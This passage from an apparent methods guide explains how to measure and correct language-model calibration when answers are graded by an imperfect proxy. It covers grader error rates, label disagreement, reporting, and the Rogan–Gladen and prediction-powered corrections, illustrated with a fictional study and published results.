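| Confidence group | Mean confidence | Accuracy by grader | Accuracy after checking | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 40% | 42% (38–46) | 7% (3–11) | 14% (7–22) |
| Middle | 65% | 60% | 58% (54–62) | 14% (7–22) | 7% (3–11) |
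| High | 90% | 85% | 71% (64–78) | 59% (49–68) | 4% (3–6) |

The error rates need the same weighting as accuracy. In the high-confidence group, an estimated 170 wrong answers passed and 120 failed, so the false accept rate is 170/290, or 59%. Without weighting, the sample's 20 wrong answers that passed and 80 that failed would give a rate of 20%.

The researcher tests for confidence-dependent errors by comparing false accept rates across the groups, and then false reject rates. Here the false accept rate rises from 7% to 59%, far more than chance would explain. The grader's errors therefore hid most of the model's overconfidence. The ECE is 0.13 with the checked accuracies, compared with 0.05 with the grader's.

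When there are many confidence levels, the researcher can use a regression instead of the table. They fit one model to the wrong answers and another to the correct ones, and test whether confidence predicts the grader's verdict in each. But finding no clear relationship does not prove that the error rates are constant. A random sample of 100 answers from a group that is 90% correct would contain only about ten wrong ones. If the grader accepted three of them, the interval for its false accept rate would run from roughly 11% to 60%.

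A study that compares several models needs a sample from each, because a grader's error rates can differ between them.

### Try other cut-offs and a length-only score

If the proxy gives a score instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the researcher should recalculate the calibration result at every plausible cut-off. Santilli and colleagues found that the best cut-off depended on the task and on how wordy the answers were. A poor choice could give nearly every answer the same mark. If the conclusion holds only within a narrow range of cut-offs, the researcher should report that range.

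The researcher should choose the main cut-off using answers that are not part of the final result. The International Network gives similar advice about prompts and settings, and describes tuning them on the final test data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final result.

Another useful check is to replace the confidence score with answer length and calculate AUROC twice, once with the proxy's marks and once with verified labels. If length gives a high AUROC only with the proxy's marks, the proxy's errors depend on length, as ROUGE's did because it favoured short answers. If length gives a high AUROC with both, it helps to predict which answers in that set are wrong. The verified AUROC needs the same sample weights as the accuracy figures.

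### When the people checking make mistakes

Human labels can be wrong too, and Choi and colleagues show that these errors affect measured accuracy in the same way as a grader's errors do. Suppose people reject 5% of correct answers and accept 5% of wrong ones. If 90% of the answers are correct, they would measure an accuracy of 86%. Collecting more labels from the same people would not remove this error.

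Having two people label each answer independently exposes some of these mistakes, and a third person can settle disagreements. None of them should see the model's confidence or the grader's verdict, since either could influence their labels. They should also be able to look up facts, because people who only compare an answer with the reference will repeat any mistake in the reference. If the labelers' reliability is unknown, one label per answer is generally not enough to determine the true accuracy.

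### When people reasonably disagree

Two people can disagree about whether an answer is correct without either being mistaken. If a model answers "44" to "How many countries are there in Europe?", one person may accept the answer and another reject it because they define Europe differently.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish three reasons why people's ratings differ. People may interpret the task differently, lose concentration, or have to choose one option when they consider several reasonable. Researchers can address the last problem by letting people select every verdict they find reasonable. In a test with five commercial language models that rated whether comments were toxic, the usual validation method selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several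 reasonable verdicts. The effect may be smaller for factual answers, which probably leave less room for interpretation.

Taking a majority vote hides reasonable disagreement and can distort measured calibration. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) examines a task in which each pair of sentences has 100 human votes on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose 60 people choose "follows" and a model gives that answer a probability of 60%. The majority label is "follows", so the model is scored as correct. Across pairs like this one, its accuracy is 100%, so its 60% confidence looks far too low.

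Baan and colleagues calculated that an ideal predictor, which always gave the exact vote shares, had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had a better ECE of 0.14. Adjusting RoBERTa's confidence with a standard method reduced its ECE to 0.03, but its predictions were still far from the vote shares.

That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual vote shares. For example, if a model predicts 80%, 15% and 5%, and the votes are 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is (20 + 15 + 5)/2, or 20 points. The adjustment reduced RoBERTa's average distance only from 26 points to 22.

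Whether the ideal predictor is miscalibrated depends on what its confidence refers to. A confidence of 60% is exactly right if it means the chance that a randomly chosen person would say "follows", but too low if it means the chance that most people would say so. The test set also exaggerates the problem, because its creators chose sentence pairs on which people had disagreed.

The argument does not apply to questions with a factual answer. If 40% of checkers get the date of a battle wrong, the date is no less certain. A researcher therefore has to separate mistakes from reasonable disagreement before deciding whether to use a single label or the vote shares.

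### What to report

A reader should be able to tell what the proxy measured, how often it was wrong and whether its errors could change the conclusion:

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as correct, with the rules for refusals and partial answers |
| Proxy | The version of the grader, its full prompt, the references and any cut-off |
| Error rates | False accepts and false rejects in each confidence group, with intervals and sample sizes |
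| Second measure | The main result under a different kind of grading |
| Largest possible change | The disagreement rate, which limits how far grading errors can move the ECE |
| Data | Every response, confidence score and verdict, so that others can regrade them |
| Claim | Calibration to the thing measured, such as "calibrated to Grader B's verdicts" |

In the example, Grader B disagrees with the checkers on an estimated 15% of answers, with an interval of 11% to 19%. A reader who had only the upper figure and the grader's ECE of 0.05 could conclude that the ECE under verified labels was between 0 and 0.24. The weighted estimate of 0.13, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.17, is more informative.

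### What published guidance recommends

Current practice often falls short of these standards. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53% came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and 16% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Its checklist for developers includes defining what they are measuring, validating any automated processing of answers and reporting the uncertainty of all main scores. It also recommends measures that preserve disagreement over subjective labels instead of reducing the labels to a single verdict.

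The reviewers gave a useful example of disclosing an imperfect proxy. They used GPT-4o mini to screen articles, compared its choices with human labels on 50 of them, and reported an F1 of 84%. They also acknowledged that the screening might have missed relevant articles.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to automated benchmarks that includes a section on analysing and reporting results (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). A later NIST announcement, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common ways of reporting results may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance or misjudge uncertainty.

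The International Network built on the NIST draft, and its guidance is more specific about graders than *Measuring what Matters*. The Network tells evaluators to compare a model grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample, and to log both the tested model's answers and the grader's verdicts. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

A calibration study needs error rates at each level of confidence, but neither the Network's guide nor the *Measuring what Matters* checklist calls for them. A representative sample of 100 of Model A's answers would contain only about 14 or 15 wrong high-confidence answers, too few to estimate the false accept rate precisely.

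### A model paragraph

The fictional study could report its main result like this:

> Model A answered 2,000 short history questions. An answer was correct if it agreed with published historical sources on everything the question asked. The model's ECE was 0.05 using Grader B's verdicts and 0.24 using exact match. Two historians checked 600 answers, 100 from each combination of three confidence groups and Grader B's two verdicts, without seeing the confidence scores or verdicts. A third historian settled disagreements. After weighting, the ECE using the historians' labels was 0.13 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.17). In the high-confidence group, mean confidence was 90% but accuracy was 71% (64% to 78%). Grader B accepted 59% of the wrong answers in that group (49% to 68%) and 7% of those in the low-confidence group (3% to 11%). Model A was therefore well calibrated to Grader B's verdicts but overconfident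 about historical accuracy when its confidence was high. The appendix contains the grader's prompt and all responses, confidence scores and labels.

### When to call a result exploratory or withdraw it

A result is exploratory if nobody has checked the proxy on similar answers, or if the check was too small to rule out the opposite conclusion. It is also exploratory if the conclusion changes between reasonable cut-offs, or if the researcher chose the definition of "correct" after seeing the results. An exploratory result can suggest what to study next, but should not support a decision such as publishing a model's answers without review.

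The researcher can correct the figure if verified labels change the size of an effect but not the conclusion, and should withdraw the claim if they reverse the conclusion. In the second case, someone who had announced that Model A was well calibrated about history would have to withdraw that statement, although the ECE of 0.05 would still correctly describe how closely the model's confidence matched Grader B's verdicts.

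Sometimes the researcher has lost the original responses by the time someone finds a serious fault, so nobody can regrade them. If the fault could reverse the conclusion, the researcher should withdraw the claim unless a new study supports it.

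## Correcting a calibration result for known grading errors

A researcher who knows how often a proxy errs can sometimes correct the calibration result instead of withdrawing it. One method works backwards from the proxy's error rates, and another adds the average error found in a checked sample. A third uses several unreliable graders and no verified labels, but requires much stronger assumptions.

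### Working backwards from the error rates

By the earlier equation, a proxy that accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and *b* of correct ones measures an accuracy of *a* + (*b* − *a*)*m*. Solving for the true accuracy *m* gives:

$$m = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - a}{b - a}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the earlier example, a proxy with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.80 measured an accuracy of 73% for answers with 90% confidence. The formula gives (0.73 − 0.10)/0.70, or 90%, which is the true accuracy. Correcting the other four groups as well lowers the ECE from 0.082 to its true value of zero.

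The formula can also return impossible values. If the same proxy accepted 8% of the answers in a group, the estimate would be −3%. Chance can produce a negative estimate this small, but a large one suggests that the error rates are wrong for those answers.

In practice, *a* and *b* are estimates from a checked sample, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected accuracy. Lee and colleagues use this formula for its variance:

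$$\frac{1}{(b-a)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-m)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n_0} + m^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{n_1}\right]$$

Here *p* is the measured accuracy, *n* is the number of answers the proxy marked, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers used to estimate *a* and *b*. Their 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, after slight adjustments that make it more reliable for small samples.

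Suppose the 73% comes from 1,000 answers, and the error rates come from 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. The interval then runs from about 80% to 100%. This range is consistent with both perfect calibration and overconfidence of nearly 10 points.

Most of this uncertainty comes from *b*, because most answers in the group are correct. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the checks. Following it here would mean checking about 40 wrong answers and 160 correct ones, which would reduce the margin of error from 11 points to 9.

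In their simulations, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Uncorrected intervals almost never contained it, except at a few levels of accuracy.

### When the two rates are close

The variance formula divides by the square of *b* − *a*, so halving that gap doubles the width of the interval if nothing else changes. In the study of solar-cell questions, Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference answer had a gap of 0.98, which multiplies the variance by 1.05. Qwen3-14B without a reference had a gap of 0.13, which multiplies it by 57. If *a* and *b* are equal, the proxy's marks contain no information about correctness.

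### Error rates that don't apply

Working backwards is only valid if *a* and *b* describe the answers being corrected. Grader B, from the fictional study of Model A, shows what can go wrong. Over all 2,000 answers, it accepted an estimated 29% of the wrong ones and 94% of the correct ones. Using those two rates for every confidence group gives:

| Confidence group | Mean confidence | Accuracy by grader | Corrected with overall rates | Accuracy after checking |
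|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 40% | 17% | 42% |
| Middle | 65% | 60% | 48% | 58% |
| High | 90% | 85% | 87% | 71% |

The correction makes the calibration estimates less accurate in every group. The corrected estimates show severe overconfidence in the low group, where the model is actually underconfident, and almost none in the high group, where the model is overconfident by 19 points. The correction used the grader's overall false accept rate, which was wrong for both groups because the actual rate was 7% in the low group and 59% in the high group.

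Estimating separate error rates for each group would fix this, but each group would then need its own checked sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that lets a grader's error rates vary between groups of answers.

Rates borrowed from another model are just as risky, and they made the error worse in the earlier comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the bias from a mismatch is proportional to 1/(*b* − *a*). It recommends reporting the gap for each model and the difference between the two gaps, with intervals.

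That check would have caught the problem in biology. With Mistral Large as the grader, the gap was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen. But it would have missed the problem in mathematics, where the gaps were 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval for their difference included zero. The two models' true accuracies on the mathematics questions differed by only 0.3 points, yet the correction with shared rates put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Without correction, the measured deficit was 4.6 points.

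Using separate grading error rates for each model avoided the false certainty, but there was still too little information. In biology, the corrected difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8.

### Adding the average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need *a* or *b*. It starts with the proxy's average mark on all the answers and adds the average error in a random checked sample:

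$$\text{estimate} = \text{mean proxy mark} + \text{mean of (verified label} - \text{proxy mark) in the sample}$$

Take Model A's high-confidence group. Grader B accepted 850 of its 1,000 answers, so the proxy's average is 85%. Suppose people check a random 200 of them and find:

| Grader's verdict | Truly correct | Truly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 136 | 34 |
| Wrong | 6 | 24 |

Each of the 6 false rejects counts as +1 and each of the 34 false accepts as −1, so the average error is −28/200, or −14 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 85% − 14%, or 71%.

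This works no matter how the grader's errors depend on confidence, because each group's correction comes from answers in that group. It requires only that the checked answers be a random sample of the group. A single correction for all the groups would not work. Grader B overstated Model A's overall accuracy by about 7 points, and subtracting 7 points from every group would give 33%, 53% and 78% instead of 42%, 58% and 71%.

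The grader's labels added little precision here. Of the 200 checked answers, 142 were correct, which gives an estimate of 71% with a margin of error of about 6.3 points. The correction, which also uses the grader's labels, reduces that margin to about 5.9 points.

A later version of the method gives the proxy a weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes it in a form equivalent to this:

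$$\text{estimate} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_{\text{all}} - \bar{g}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average verified label, and the other two terms are the proxy's average marks on all the answers and on the checked sample. Setting the weight to 0 removes the proxy, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the proxy is biased. If a random sample happens to include too many answers that the proxy accepted, it probably also includes too many correct ones, and the difference between the proxy's two averages adjusts for that.

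The best weight for this group is about 0.6, which lowers the margin to 5.5 points. The 200 checks are then as informative as about 257 checks would be without the grader.

### How the two corrections compare

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. It also shows that, for right-or-wrong marks, the weighted version with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. This version amounts to estimating the share of correct answers separately among those the grader accepted and those it rejected, then weighting each estimate by the size of its group. The weighted check of Model A in the previous section used this method.

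To see the size of the difference, suppose that 70% of a group's answers are correct, people check a random 200 and the grader marks a very large number. Their formulas give these 95% margins of error, in percentage points:

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | With the best weight | Checked labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
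| 10% | 90% | 5.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 80% | 9.2 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 30% | 70% | 15.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 40% | 60% | 34 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 |

With a poor grader, the Rogan–Gladen estimator is far less precise than simply ignoring the grader. The weighted method mostly ignores it automatically.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using two model graders and human votes on 10% of the comparisons. Across 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 for the weighted method and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are almost useless for estimating a win rate, which can only range from 0 to 1.

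The narrower intervals are less impressive than they look, because the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give a width of roughly 0.23 to 0.26 by the usual formula. Nothing suggests that the graders, whose gaps between *b* and *a* were 0.14 to 0.46, reduced the number of human labels needed.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator's one advantage is that it still works if the checked answers come from a set with a different accuracy, provided that *a* and *b* are the same. Suppose the proxy has *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.80, and a researcher checks answers from a model that is 90% accurate. The proxy understates that model's accuracy by 17 points. For a model that is 50% accurate, the proxy gives 45%. Adding 17 points to that result gives 62%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 50%.

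Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation and prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. Their argument applies to labels collected in advance for some other purpose. A calibration study that draws its checked sample from its own answers doesn't have this problem, and should normally use prediction-powered inference in each confidence group.

### Small groups

A calibration study divides its labels among groups, and some groups may get very few. The weighted method is weakest in those groups, because researchers normally estimate the weight from the same labels. Its inventors wrote that it would "always improve" on intervals computed from the labels alone, but they had proved this only for large samples.

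Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied small samples in *No Free Lunch*. They found that for normally distributed data, the method beats using the *n* labels alone only if the correlation between proxy and truth is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. Right-or-wrong marks aren't normally distributed, but Mani and colleagues suggest this threshold as a rule of thumb, and most graders in use would meet it.

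The intervals are a more serious concern because the usual calculation treats the estimated weight as known. It therefore always gives a narrower interval than the labels alone would, even when the estimate is less accurate. In a test on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the labels in half, estimating the weight on each half and applying it to the other. But splitting raises the correlation needed, to about 0.35 for 20 labels.

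Neither correction removes the upward bias that chance gaps cause in ECE.

### Estimating ECE without verified labels

Hanada and Futami estimate ECE when nobody knows which answers are correct but several unreliable annotators have marked each one. They first replace every mark with a corrected label:

$$\text{corrected label} = \frac{\text{mark} - a}{b - a}$$

With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.80, an accepted answer gets a corrected label of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. These values are meaningful only when averaged over a group of answers. If the grader accepts 73% of a group, the average is 0.73 × 1.29 − 0.27 × 0.14, or 0.90, which matches the Rogan–Gladen result. Hanada and Futami use these averages to calculate ECE, which they call noise-corrected ECE. With several annotators, they average the corrected labels and can give more weight to the more reliable annotators.

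The new part is finding *a* and *b* without the truth. If annotators' errors are independent, two annotators tend to agree only because both respond to whether the answer is correct. Across all the answers, the covariance of their marks is:

$$(b_1 - a_1)(b_2 - a_2)\,m(1-m)$$

Three annotators who each accept or reject an answer can produce eight patterns of marks. The frequencies of those patterns add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the overall accuracy and each annotator's two error rates.

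Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and three annotators each accept 10% of wrong answers (*a* = 0.10) and 80% of correct ones (*b* = 0.80). All three accept about 359 answers, exactly two accept 277, exactly one accepts 140 and none accepts 224. Only two explanations fit these counts: the true one, and one in which 300 answers are correct and the annotators accept 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. Assuming that the annotators are better than chance rules out the second.

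Two annotators supply only three numbers for estimating five unknowns. Hanada and Futami solve this by splitting the answers into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. The method works only if the two groups differ in accuracy, and the estimates become unstable if the difference is small.

### Recalibrating to noisy marks

Hanada and Futami also tested what happens when researchers adjust a model's confidence to fit noisy marks. They used four public datasets and six types of prediction model, and simulated two to four annotators who made errors at fixed rates. They compared three adjustments. Temperature scaling fits one number that makes every confidence more or less extreme, Platt scaling fits a shift as well, and fixed-bin adjustment replaces each confidence with the average mark in its bin. The table gives the ECE against the original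 labels, with the result for raw marks first and for corrected labels second:

| Dataset | Before adjustment | Temperature | Platt | Fixed bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.066 | 0.122 → 0.030 | 0.123 → 0.024 | 0.092 → 0.008 |
| CreditDefault | 0.084 | 0.125 → 0.055 | 0.101 → 0.024 | 0.091 → 0.015 |
| HMDA | 0.064 | 0.153 → 0.044 | 0.140 → 0.020 | 0.114 → 0.008 |
| MEPS | 0.107 | 0.191 → 0.121 | 0.118 → 0.034 | 0.106 → 0.024 |

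Adjusting to the raw marks made calibration worse in 11 of the 12 cases and left it about the same in the other. This kind of adjustment teaches the model to predict what the annotators will say. Adjusting to the corrected labels improved calibration in every case except temperature scaling on MEPS.

These results are favourable to the correction, because the simulated annotators erred independently and at rates that did not depend on confidence. A second test used real human errors. In CIFAR-10N, three people labelled each of 50,000 small photographs, and Hanada and Futami reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles. They then adjusted the confidence of CLIP, an image model, using fixed bins:

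| Version of the model's confidence | ECE against people's votes | ECE against reference labels | Noise-corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Adjusted to raw votes | 0.005 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Adjusted to corrected labels | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With only the votes, a researcher would conclude that the first adjustment nearly eliminated miscalibration and that the second made it worse. Using the reference labels reverses both conclusions. Noise-corrected ECE came close to the reference figures without using them, although nobody had verified that the errors met the method's assumptions. However, the task of telling animals from vehicles is easy and has a clear answer, and the annotators were people rather than language models.

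### When graders share mistakes

The method assumes that annotators err independently on any given answer, but language models often do not. Suppose three graders accept all 700 correct answers in a set of 1,000, plus the same 60 wrong ones that repeat a common misconception. Because they agree on every answer, the method estimates that all three are perfect and that accuracy is 76% instead of 70%, and the error cannot be detected from the marks alone.

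Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem with nine language models from seven families. The models did the earlier task of judging how two sentences are related, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For *k* graders with average correlation *r*, the number of independent graders that would be equally informative is:

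$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

For nine graders this gives 2.2, and adding more graders could not raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was 72% accurate, while independent graders with the same error rates would reach about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent graders who agreed would nearly always be right.

Dawid and Skene published the standard statistical model for repeated labels in 1979, and Hanada and Futami use it for three or more annotators. Neither this model nor weighting the graders by accuracy closed more than 11% of the shortfall in any of Kohli's datasets. The sample was deliberately chosen to include many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Graders' errors might be less correlated on short factual answers, but a researcher would need verified labels to find out.

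The method also fails when grading errors vary with confidence. The grader that favoured assertive wording would still make an uninformative confidence score look informative. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a similar limit for rankings. If a grader prefers a certain style, its comparisons alone are not enough to distinguish that preference from real quality, but a few trusted labels can be used to test the assumption behind a correction.

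Having several graders is more useful once verified labels exist. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) used such labels to turn the votes of many graders into a probability. Keeping all the graders usually gave better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate few. Weak graders can still help, because their disagreement often marks a difficult case. With two options, a grader that is reliably right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because a researcher can reverse the weaker grader's votes.

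### When to buy more verified labels

Lee and colleagues compared two ways to estimate a model's accuracy with the same labeling budget. The first uses human labels to estimate a grader's error rates, then applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to unlimited machine grades. The second calculates accuracy directly from the human labels. If the grader is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, the first method can be more precise only when the grader's accuracy is above about 85% and the model's accuracy is not too close to 0% or 100%.

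This matters for calibration because high-confidence answers are often mostly correct. If 90% of a group's answers are correct, the grader needs to be about 93% accurate. In the example at the start of this section, using 200 labels to estimate the error rates gave a margin of 11 points. Directly checking 200 randomly chosen answers would give a margin of about 4 points.

Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

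Prediction-powered inference is less demanding, but its savings are also limited. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, if the grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of verified labels needed by more than half. For Model A's high-confidence group, Grader B saved the equivalent of about 57 checks. If each check cost $2, the saving would be about $114, less than many researchers would spend building and testing the correction.

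Comparing the calibration of two models can take far more labels than either correction is likely to save. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) drew repeated random samples of different sizes to find how many labels were needed to tell reliably which of two models had the lower ECE, and one comparison needed about 750.

New labels are also the better choice when the only known error rates come from another model or dataset, or when a confidence group has no checked answers. If the grader accepts correct and incorrect answers at similar rates, it may be better to improve the grader first, for example by giving it reference answers.
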